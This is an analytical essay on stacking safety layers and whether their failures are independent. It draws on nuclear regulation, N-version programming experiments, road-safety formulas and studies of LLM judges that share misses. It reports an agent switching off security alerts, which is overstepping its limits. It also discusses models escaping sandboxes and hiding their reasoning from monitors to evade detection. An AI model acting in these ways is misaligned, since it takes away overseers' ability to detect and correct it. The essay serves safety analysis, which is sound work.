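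A combined figure hides gaps in the evidence behind it. A miss rate of 0.6% looks the same whether its inputs came from thousands of tests on the current model or from tests on last year's model and an engineer's guess.

Supporters also argue that extra layers matter most when the analysts were wrong, whereas a calculation covers only the failures that the analysts thought of. Suppose the analysts calculate that 6 attempts in 1,000 get through the layers in the running example, but there is a 5% chance that they have overlooked something that would let 300 through. The expected number is then 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 300 = 20.7, of which 15 come from the possible oversight.

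Suppose the team can add one more layer. A second text filter would cut the 6 to 0.6 but wouldn't help if the analysis is wrong, so the expected number would fall to 15.6. A spending limit would leave the 6 unchanged but halve the 300, so the expected number would fall to 13.2. The spending limit is the better choice, but it has no effect in the team's own calculation. The 5% and the 300 are invented, and a real team could hardly measure them, so supporters prefer to argue for the spending limit in words.

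### Defence in depth in nuclear regulation

The model for this position is nuclear safety. The NRC defines defence in depth as several independent and redundant layers, so that a plant never relies on only one of them, however robust it is. Under the NRC's 1980 fire rules, a plant must prevent fires, detect and put out those that start anyway, and make sure that a fire can't prevent a safe shutdown even if nobody puts it out.

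Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, engineers reviewing a proposed change to a plant's equipment consider whether it makes the barriers less independent, introduces a new common-cause failure, or relies on staff training to make up for weaker hardware. They can answer much of this by comparing the plant before and after the change. If two pumps had separate power supplies and will now share one, engineers don't need a joint failure probability to see that the pumps will be less independent.

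But the guide is about how to use probabilistic risk assessment. Plants calculate the risk and then also consider defence in depth. Nuclear practice therefore supports keeping a layer that looks unnecessary from the calculation, but it gives much weaker support for not calculating at all.

The principles also don't determine how much protection is enough. The NRC once allowed the Indian Point plant, near New York City, to use insulation that withstands fire for 24 minutes on cables that control emergency shutdown, although the rule required an hour. A federal judge found the decision neither arbitrary nor capricious. The plant has the same number of layers with either insulation, so counting layers can't show whether 24 minutes is enough. That depends on how long a fire would burn and how fast the crew would reach it.

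### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Ideally this would be a full safety case demonstrating that the risk is acceptable, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that such a case will be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

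The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. One recommendation, which bears on dependence between layers, is to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that hand out rewards. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the graders could read it too, training might teach the model to keep its intentions out of the reasoning, and the alignment layer would then damage the monitoring layer. The recommendation is a good reason to expect less dependence between the layers, but we don't know how much would remain.

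The second account is OpenAI's 18 November post on managing risk from training to deployment. OpenAI names four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. It judges whether the layers are sufficient together, and relies on different ones at different stages. During research, it relies mainly on containment. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring once its own staff use a model, because the model can then reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. For public release, the post covers misuse and misalignment at scale.

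OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxes alone can't hold highly capable models. That describes one layer's weakness, but to judge the combination, a reader would also need to know how often monitoring catches a model that has already left its sandbox. IT Home reports that OpenAI can stop further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an order, and that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them reached the internet on 20 September. A reader can't derive a miss rate from that response time or from the length of the pause.

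OpenAI has also disclosed a case in which a failure of one layer disabled another. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it switched off security alerts. A safety case that described alignment and monitoring under separate headings could easily miss such a failure.

The number of layers depends partly on how the safeguards are described. In August, OpenAI had grouped its safeguards under three principles, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) lists as monitoring, alignment and security measures. The count of four layers in November does not clearly mean greater safety. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) counts five practices across frontier developers: filtering training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access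 control, and evaluation before release. Evaluation informs decisions about release and about the other safeguards, but does not itself stop any misuse attempt.

Companies have mostly described how much risk reduction is enough in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rules out deploying a model with High capability until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can reject it.

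*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements at the other two large developers. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to "acceptable levels". At Google DeepMind, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Someone at each company has to decide what counts as sufficient or acceptable, and an outsider can't reproduce that decision from the policy's wording alone.

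### A procedure for residual risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, describes how a developer could document such a decision. Their procedure follows ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014, an international guide to including safety in standards, and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The developer first tries to eliminate a hazard. If that is impossible, the developer reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm, records everything it did about the remaining risk, and passes the decision to the risk owner.

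Their example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. The model has this ability because its training data include relevant material, and there is too much data to remove the hazard completely.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback, so that it learns to refuse. This method is imperfect, so the model may need further guardrails.
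3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before answering, to reduce the harmful answers that remain.

The risk owner may then accept a possible side effect of training on human feedback, a model more likely to flatter its users.

The procedure correctly applies each step to the risk left by the one before, and it produces a record that critics can challenge. But steps 2 and 3 both train the same model, so one jailbreak might well defeat both. To find out, the developer would have to measure a conditional miss rate by testing deliberative alignment on requests that got past the earlier training. The example doesn't require that test. It also ends with the risk owner accepting the risk of flattery, rather than the weapons risk that the three steps were meant to reduce, and it doesn't estimate how much weapons risk remains.

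Feakins and colleagues do without a combined figure partly because they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly on AI systems, whose behaviour is uncertain and varies from run to run. They also note that if the possible harm includes the end of humanity, its severity appears infinite, so even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite. They instead use a British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a risk owner may stop adding safeguards when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

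The risk owner can't apply that rule without the missing number, because they have to know roughly how large the improvement would be. In the running example, layer 3 stops 14 of the 20 attempts that reach it if the layers are independent, and none if it misses everything that the first two miss. Spending a million dollars on layer 3 might be reasonable in the first case but would be a waste in the second.

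Their better argument is that many AI safety cases rely too heavily on a developer finding nothing wrong just before release. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because planes didn't crash in tests. A record of design decisions can include facts that clean test results can't show, such as that two monitors run on separate hardware.

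### Stopping conditions and tests of failure

The separate test results in the running example are consistent with a stack that lets through 6 attempts in 1,000 and with one that lets through 100. Developers with those two stacks could write almost identical qualitative safety cases, so a reader couldn't tell which stack was better. Leaving out the product avoids a misleading figure but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

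Supporters can reply that a developer should say in advance what would make it stop. In an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found that three developers' policies set conditions for halting if their safeguards were insufficient. Such a condition is weak because people will disagree about whether safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI now has a more specific condition, under which work in its training environments stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

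A rule like this limits the damage even if nobody knows how often the sandbox fails. If monitoring has the same chance, c, of detecting each escape, the expected number of undetected escapes before the first detected one is

(1 − c)/c.

If c is 0.9, the developer can expect about 0.1 undetected escapes before work stops. If c is 0.5, it can expect one, and if c is 0.1, nine. A worse sandbox makes work stop sooner but doesn't change these numbers. The developer still needs to know c, which is 1 minus the monitor's conditional miss rate on escapes, but it doesn't need the sandbox's miss rate or the joint miss rate.

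The formula fails if the same weakness lets every escape go undetected. For example, a model that has learned to hide from the monitor could escape repeatedly without triggering the rule. Stopping also doesn't help if the harm is complete before anyone can act. Thirty-five seconds is probably fast enough for a slow leak of information, but it may not be for an attack that copies itself to other machines.

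OpenAI has proposed a similar condition for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each set level of capability, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

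The other part of the reply is to assume that a layer has failed and check whether the rest hold, as in the nuclear fire rules. OpenAI gives its auditor agents large amounts of computing power to provoke misbehaviour so that it can check whether its safeguards still detect and contain that misbehaviour. The equivalent test for a proposed new layer is to try it on cases the existing layers missed, as Yang did. If it catches even one, it adds something, though showing how much takes many more cases.

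Outsiders are starting to check some of this. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro, 2026) reports that four organisations will examine alignment and safeguards inside OpenAI. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests do not elicit subversion, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these claims from OpenAI's announcement.

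Each claim could turn out false on its own, so the list is more useful than a general assurance. But the claims depend on one another, much as layers do. If models can hide the reasoning behind subversion, the fourth claim is false, and the second and third also lose much of their support because testers and monitors could have missed what they were looking for. So even with 90% confidence in each of the four claims, the set deserves no more trust than the evidence for the fourth supports.

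Apollo plans to publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

### When another layer is the wrong use of effort

An argument from layers can make every added layer look worthwhile, even when a capable attacker could get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a state that knows of undisclosed flaws in the software.

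Suppose a developer must choose between four filters that each miss half of all ordinary attempts and one stronger layer that misses 10% of every kind of attempt. If the filters are independent on ordinary attempts, about 6% of those get past all four, compared with 10% for the stronger layer. But if a tenth of all attempts come from experts who can beat every filter, about 16% of all attempts get past the filters, while the stronger layer still misses 10%. The expert attempts are probably also the most dangerous.

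Extra layers also give attackers more components to exploit, can interfere with one another, and make the safety case harder to check. A team with one researcher may do better to finish one layer than to start three. Some layers reduce risk far more per dollar than others, so splitting a budget evenly among them wastes most of it.

When the possible adversary is an AI system more capable than its overseers, there is a good case for preferring one strong argument, short enough for reviewers to check every step, to several vaguer ones. But few arguments that strong are available, and reviewers may miss a flaw even in a strong one. A second layer guards against that flaw only if it would still work when the first argument is wrong.

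## Whether combined effects match the formulas: software and road safety

Software engineers have tested whether a second program still works when the first is wrong. *N-version programming*, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs, helps most if the programs fail independently. Road engineers have similarly checked their formulas for the combined effect of measures such as rumble strips and wider shoulders against crash records from roads that got both.

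### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that reads points from a radar and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students each wrote a version without discussing it with the others. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each version, because a single set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

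They then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs.

| Versions that failed together | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The observed number is ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which requires a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations.

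The tenfold figure understates the problem for any two versions, because an input on which four versions fail is a joint failure for six pairs. Counted by pairs, the table shows that two versions failed together on an average of about 13 of the million inputs. Two independent versions with the average failure rate of 0.07% would fail together about once in two million inputs, so multiplying the failure rates underestimates joint failures by a factor of about 26. This happens even though the failure correlation φ for an average pair is only about 0.02, which most people would round to zero.

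Some of the shared failures occurred because several programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision that the specification required. Other shared failures fit Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty more closely. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* that some versions with unrelated mistakes still failed on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult for almost any program.

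Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible group of three versions would have performed under a majority vote, and the average group failed about a nineteenth as often as the average single version. If versions failed independently, each at a rate of p, a group of three would fail at a rate of about 3p², which here would have been an improvement of nearly 500 times. A buyer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 25.

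### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed N-version programming. They objected that the programmers were students, that the program was small, and that the experiment did not follow the strict development rules the method requires. They also thought 200 tests were far too few for software that lives would depend on.

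In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight and Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that they had tested one assumption and had never claimed that extra versions were useless. They had also limited their conclusion to the program they studied. They responded to criticism of their choice of programmers by pointing out that the UCLA group's own experiments had used students.

The reply is convincing on the main point. Anyone who calculates a system's reliability by multiplying failure rates is claiming that the failures are independent, and one careful counterexample is enough to show that separate authors don't guarantee this. The critics' objections are more relevant to the size of the effect. Professional teams and longer testing would surely have lowered the failure rates, and might have raised or lowered the factor of 26. More testing reduces the correlation if it mostly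 finds shared faults, and increases it if it mostly finds faults unique to one version.

A later NASA experiment met some of the objections. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, studied twenty versions of a larger program that processed navigation sensor data. Teams at four universities, including UCLA, wrote the versions. These also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

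### Deliberately different methods

In these experiments, people with similar training worked from one specification in broadly the same way. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, asked what would happen if the teams had to use different development methods. Let θ_A and θ_B be the difficulty of an input for programs written by methods A and B, respectively. Then one program of each kind will fail together at a rate equal to the mean of θ_Aθ_B. As with any two layers for which different attempts are hard to stop, this rate is the product of the two programs' failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. If the covariance is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

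Suppose half of the inputs mainly test geometry and the other half timing. Programs written by method A fail on 1% of the geometry inputs and 3% of the timing inputs, while programs written by method B do the reverse. Every program fails on 2% of inputs overall, so multiplying their failure rates gives a prediction that any two fail together on 4 inputs in 10,000. Two programs written by the same method fail together on 5 in 10,000, the average of 0.01² and 0.03². Two programs written by different methods fail together on 3 in 10,000, which is 0.01 × 0.03.

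Littlewood and Miller also give a reason to mix methods when nobody knows how the difficulties are related. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative,

mean of θ_Aθ_B ≤ ½ (mean of θ_A² + mean of θ_B²).

A mixed pair is therefore never worse than the average of an A pair and a B pair. A team that can't tell which method is better should use one of each. If it knows that method A is much better, using A twice may be best.

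The proof shows that programs built with different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but not that any real pair does. A developer who claims a negative covariance still has to run both programs on the same inputs and count the failures. Even so, the result implies that when people evaluate a second version, whether the two teams find different things hard should matter more to them than whether the teams worked in isolation.

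### Road measures installed together

Road engineers can't run a million randomized trials of a measure such as rumble strips, so they have much less data than software researchers. *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects of road safety measures* (Elvik, 2009) compared only a few studies, and their results were consistent with both the plain product and the product with an exponent. A study of a whole programme in the Australian state of Victoria between 1990 and 1996 indicated that measures lose some of their effect when combined, which favours the exponent, but this evidence comes from a single programme.

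The tie isn't surprising, because the two formulas give nearly the same result for typical road measures. If two measures each have a factor of 0.9, 81% of crashes remain by multiplication and 82.7% with the exponent. To tell these apart with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to count around 9,000 crashes after the measures were in place, even if they knew exactly how many to expect without them.

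State agencies have chosen their own methods. In a 2003 survey that FHWA reports, seven states multiplied factors together with no limit on how many, South Carolina counted only the strongest measure, and West Virginia relied on judgment about the crash pattern.

FHWA's own 2011 test used a single pair of measures on rural two-lane roads. Widening the shoulder has a factor of 0.86 and adding rumble strips has a factor of 0.85, which multiply to 0.73. Two studies had measured the pair together, and found 0.63 in Minnesota and 0.81 in California. The product falls between these results, as does a version that halves the effect of the second measure (0.79). Counting only the rumble strips gives 0.85, a smaller reduction than either study found.

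FHWA calls its work a starting point, and this test can't show much. FHWA estimated standard errors of 0.057 and 0.073 for the two factors. If those errors are independent, the 95% interval for the product of the factors runs from about 0.58 to 0.89, which includes both measurements and all five estimates that FHWA compared. The only sign of overlap came from comparing the separate effects in the Minnesota study with the combined effect in California. In the Minnesota study itself, the pair cut crashes by 37%, more than the sum of the separate reductions of 14% and 15%.

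It also cites two broader checks that were less favourable to multiplication. Mounce (2005) found that multiplication overestimated the actual reduction in most cases. Turner, using New Zealand data, found that every method he tried overestimated it, and suggested taking two thirds of the reduction that multiplication predicts. FHWA doubts that a single fraction based on limited data from one country would suit other places.

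Some of this overestimation may come from multiplying whole-risk factors for measures that act on only one pathway, rather than from overlap between the measures. In an example from the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Development and Application of Crash Modification Factors* (2022), two measures affect the same 30% of crashes. Multiplying their factors for all crashes gives an estimate that 70% of crashes will remain, but 76% remain even if each measure keeps its full percentage effect on the crashes it affects. The gap arises because the factors for all crashes include crashes that neither measure affects, but an analyst who measured 76% could easily attribute it to overlap.

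Park, Abdel-Aty and Lee (2014) ran a fairer test than FHWA's in *Exploration and comparison of crash modification factors for multiple treatments on rural multilane roadways*, because they measured the separate effects and the combined effect in the same area. They studied shoulder widening and rumble strips in Florida, with 360 untreated reference sites. Four of the methods they compared came closer to the measured results than the others, so again no single formula was best. They recommend applying the methods separately to each crash type and injury level, which would also avoid the mistake of mixing different kinds of crashes.

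They also found that roads with both measures generally had fewer crashes than roads with one, but a single measure did better than the pair where the shoulder was already nine feet wide or more. Every formula discussed so far takes only the separate factors as inputs, so none could predict this reversal unless engineers re-estimated those factors for each shoulder width. Even then, the method that counts only the stronger measure would have been too optimistic.

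Measures can also strengthen each other. Painting the edge line over a rumble strip gives the paint a vertical face that drivers can see better in wet weather. The separate factors for edge lines and shoulder rumble strips are 0.97 and 0.92, so adding or multiplying gives 0.89 for the pair. The National Academies give measured factors between 0.53 and 0.86 for painted edgeline strips, but these cover only crashes in which a vehicle left the road, so the comparison is loose. They also mention a New York study in which resurfacing a road seemed to harm safety by itself but improved it when combined with other work.

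To test the formulas properly, the National Academies' researchers needed good factors for two separate measures and for the pair, all from similar roads. They found few such sets and had to estimate new ones for three pairs:

- rumble strips on the centre line and on the shoulder
- wider lanes and wider shoulders
- a better intersection angle and better sight distance

Sites where a road agency had added one measure and then the other were especially useful because they show the effect of the second measure given the first, which is the road-safety equivalent of a conditional miss rate.

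They concluded that no method is best in all cases. Where both factors are below 1, the exponent formula was generally the most accurate, although they said it has no theoretical justification. They did not test combinations of three or more measures. For those, they suggested combining the two strongest measures, then combining the result with the next strongest, and so on. However, FHWA had already warned that errors in different pairs can cancel, making a product of three factors appear accurate by chance.

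Their comparison of four methods shows when the choice matters:

| Method | Factors 0.95 and 0.95 | Factors 0.95 and 0.70 | Factors 0.70 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest measure only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product with exponent | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Plain product | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Adding reductions | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The estimates for two weak measures are within five percentage points of each other, but those for two strong measures range from a 30% to a 60% reduction.

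### The Highway Administration's procedure

The procedure that Gross now teaches for the Highway Administration starts by looking for a measured factor for the combination. Some exist, such as 0.57 for installing a traffic signal together with left-turn lanes. If there is none, engineers define the site and the crashes they care about, judge how far the measures overlap, and class each measure's effect as small (under 10%), medium (10–25%) or large (over 25%). When both factors apply to the same type and severity of crash, they choose a method as follows:

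| Factors | Overlap in the crashes that the measures prevent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One or both above 1 | Any | Multiply |
| Both below 1 | None, or the measures strengthen each other | Add the reductions, up to 100% |
| Both below 1 | Some | Strongest measure only, or product with exponent, whichever predicts the greater reduction |
| Both below 1 | Complete | Strongest measure only |

When the factors apply to different crashes, engineers add the savings, as for any controls on separate pathways.

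Unlike Gross's table, the National Academies' version uses the classes of effect size, which causes an odd jump in its predictions. If two partly overlapping measures each have a factor of 0.91, both are classed as small, so engineers count only one and predict a 9% reduction. If one factor is 0.89 instead, that measure is medium, so the exponent formula applies and the predicted reduction rises to 17%. Using whichever method predicts the greater reduction removes the jump, since the exponent formula already gives 16% for the first pair.

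The two versions also differ on measures that increase crashes. When a combination includes one, the National Academies recommend, as a general rule, counting only the measure with the lowest factor, while Gross multiplies the factors. For factors of 0.8 and 1.2, the National Academies' rule gives 0.8, as though the harmful measure had no effect, and multiplying gives 0.96. Multiplying is therefore the better choice for an engineer checking whether a second measure undoes the first.

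The most important input, the amount of overlap, is still a judgment. Engineers make it by thinking about which crashes each measure would prevent, and two engineers could reasonably disagree. If two measures each have a factor of 0.7, an engineer who sees no overlap predicts a 60% reduction, one who sees some overlap predicts 39%, and one who sees complete overlap predicts 30%. The procedure requires each engineer to write down which kind of overlap they assumed, which makes the disagreement easy to find.

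### What carries over to other fields

Road evidence can make multiplication look safer than it is, because most road measures fail to prevent most crashes. In the worst measurement in FHWA's test, from California, the combined figure was 0.81 and the product was 0.73, which is only a tenth too low. But if the two measures are treated as layers that miss 86% and 85% of crashes, those figures imply a failure correlation of about 0.64. The same correlation between two layers that each miss 1% of attempts would make the product too low by a factor of 64. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a correlation of only 0.02 made the product too low by a factor of 26, because the programs failed so rarely. AI safeguards that stop 90% or 99% of attempts have failure rates closer to those of the programs than to those of the road measures.

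For the same reason, the exponent formula's good results on roads don't justify using it on strong layers, where it can predict that a stack does worse than its best layer alone. The rule about adding reductions doesn't carry over to measures that strengthen each other, either. It has no derivation and predicts a larger combined reduction than multiplying does. For two layers that each stop 90% of attempts, adding and capping at 100% would predict that nothing gets through.

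The evidence from software and road safety doesn't involve an attacker. Drivers react to road improvements, for instance by going faster on a new surface, but they don't search for the one stretch of road where every measure fails. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, so the two inputs on which eight versions failed hardly affected the average. An attacker who found one of them could send it every time. Even an accurate joint miss rate from random inputs is therefore weak evidence about attacks.

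The method for testing a formula can still be used for AI safeguards. A test is convincing only if the separate and combined effects are measured under the same conditions, as they were in Florida and in Knight and Leveson's experiment but not in FHWA's comparison of Minnesota with California. For AI safeguards, this means running each layer and the whole stack on the same attempts.

The failure figure from the software experiment covers only the mistakes that programmers made in following the specification. All 27 versions and the reference program came from that one specification, so if it had been wrong, every version would have given the same wrong answer as the reference program, and Knight and Leveson would have counted no failures. AI developers should expect the same gap in their own tests. Two AI safeguards may share a model, and even two built on different models may follow the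 same written policy. If the policy leaves out a kind of attack, both can let it through, and testers who use that policy to decide which attempts are harmful won't record a miss.

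## Whether AI safeguards fail together

Two studies from 2026 ran several AI safeguards on the same attempts and counted the attempts that got past more than one. Yang (October) tested layers that check what an AI agent is about to do, and found that two language models shared many of their misses, while a language model and a set of fixed rules shared few. Alotaibi and Ahmed (August) tested jailbreak defences with attacks that adapted to each defence. Most of the defences stopped almost nothing, so it was hard to tell whether any two shared a weakness.

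### Rules and judges

Yang tested five layers, one made up of 174 text-matching rules and four that each used an AI model as a judge. Three judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and its operator recorded the fourth as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each layer received the same 1,119 proposed actions, such as server commands, and had to allow each one, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human.

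The earlier examples came from the 560 of these actions that deserved a block. Of those, 1.3% were missed by both the rules and Opus, close to the product of their miss rates, while 5.2% were missed by both Haiku and Opus, nearly five times the product of theirs. With referrals counted as misses, the failure correlation φ was between 0.33 and 0.60 for all six pairs of judges, and between −0.03 and 0.05 for the four pairings of the rules with a judge.

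Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Yang also ran a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on two of the three sets of actions. Its φ with OpenAI's judge was 0.50, well within the range for the original four.

The rules' misses and the judges' misses may still be somewhat dependent. The rules and Opus shared only 7 misses, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the product of their separate miss rates. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang set a standard for counting a pair as independent, and no pair met it.

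### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each overlap into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is how many independent layers of the same average strength would let through as much as the real stack does:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions and shared 29 misses, so

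n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32.

The two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The rules and Opus are equivalent to 2.06, just above 2, because they shared slightly fewer misses than would be expected if their misses were independent. All four judges together are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones when referrals count as misses.

Two layers with equal miss rates score 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. With unequal miss rates, the lowest possible score is higher. Layers 1 and 3 of the running example miss 10% and 30% of attempts, so g is 0.173. If layer 3 missed everything that layer 1 missed, it would add nothing. The joint miss rate would be 0.10, but the score would still be 1.31, almost as high as that of Haiku and Opus. Yang therefore gives the lowest possible score next to each result. For Haiku and Opus, it is 1.00.

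The score measures how independent the layers are, not how many attempts they stop. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attempts score 2 and let through 25%, while Haiku and Opus together score 1.32 and let through 5.2%.

The score can even fall when a layer improves. A pack of extra rules for cloud systems lowered the rules' own miss rate but caught nothing that the stacks of judges had missed. On the set of cloud actions, the pack caught 15 more bad actions, but all four judges had already caught them. The rules and Opus shared one miss on that set with and without the pack, but their score fell from 2.05 to 1.88. The pack neither helped nor harmed the stack, though the lower score might suggest harm and the better miss rate might suggest a benefit. Counting how many of the stack's misses the pack caught avoids both errors.

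### Referrals to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 bad actions to a human. The Claude judges referred between 2 and 17, and the rules referred 3. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions, or 1.4%, and was easily the best judge. If a referral counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 55, or 9.8%, about the same as Opus.

Yang found that counting referrals as catches rather than misses reversed five conclusions, always in favour of the judge that referred most. One conclusion was about the value of a fourth judge. GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were referrals. Another was about mixing vendors, which appears to help when referrals count as catches, because pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored 1.40 to 1.57 layers and pairs of Claude models scored 1.21 to 1.32. The gap halves when referrals count as misses.

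The choice also decides which stack looks better in Yang's counts of joint misses:

| Stack | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges | 5 | 19 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 14 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 14 |

In the first column, the four judges do better than the rules combined with any one Claude model, but in the second they do worse than the rules combined with any single judge.

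A human reviewer is another layer with its own miss rate, so neither column fits every company. If a reviewer stopped 80% of the 47 bad actions that GPT-5.5 referred, about 9 would go ahead, and the judge and reviewer together would miss about 17 of the 560, or 3.1%. Yang had no human layer to measure. The second column fits a company where nobody reads referrals.

### How well Yang's result carries over

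The rules missed about 6% of bad actions in each of two sets that their developers had used to tune or patch them. In the third set, which covered cloud systems, they missed 46 of 87 (53%). Even if the rules and the judges fail independently on that set, the rules let through about half of the bad actions that a judge misses.

All three sets came from the project that produced the rules. Yang also tried 558 risky commands that another team had collected, which were much harder to catch. The rules missed 77% of them and the Claude judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10 on the original sets but 0.43 to 0.49 on these commands. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19. How independently the rules and judges fail therefore depends a good deal on which actions the agent proposes.

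Shared difficulty explains part of the overlap between judges, but it isn't clear how much. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. By this measure, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess in joint misses, depending on which other layers were included and how referrals were counted.

The overlap held up when the models changed, even though their miss rates differed. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 bad actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. In a repeat of the experiment with fixed model versions, including Sonnet 4.6, the overlap score was still 1.20 to 1.37 for pairs of judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for pairs with the rules. A team could therefore reuse last year's estimate of how two judges overlap more safely than last year's miss rates. It should also record which model answers each request. When Yang asked for Opus 5, the service supplied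 Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches, and usually the only notice was a field in the log.

### Errors shared across vendors

Language models from different companies also often make the same mistakes outside safety work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers.

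Models from different companies can also be closely related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. When they used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI judge could similarly approve an agent's bad action because it would have made the same mistake.

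Two smaller studies had similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, while giving 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from events that would have surprised everybody, so it can't be used as the φ between two safeguards. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but it covers only 46 questions and the result was not statistically significant.

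*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers a closer comparison to stacked safeguards, which fail only when every safeguard fails. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of legal questions, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. If each model had gotten half of the questions wrong independently, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%. A majority vote of the models got 84.3% right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

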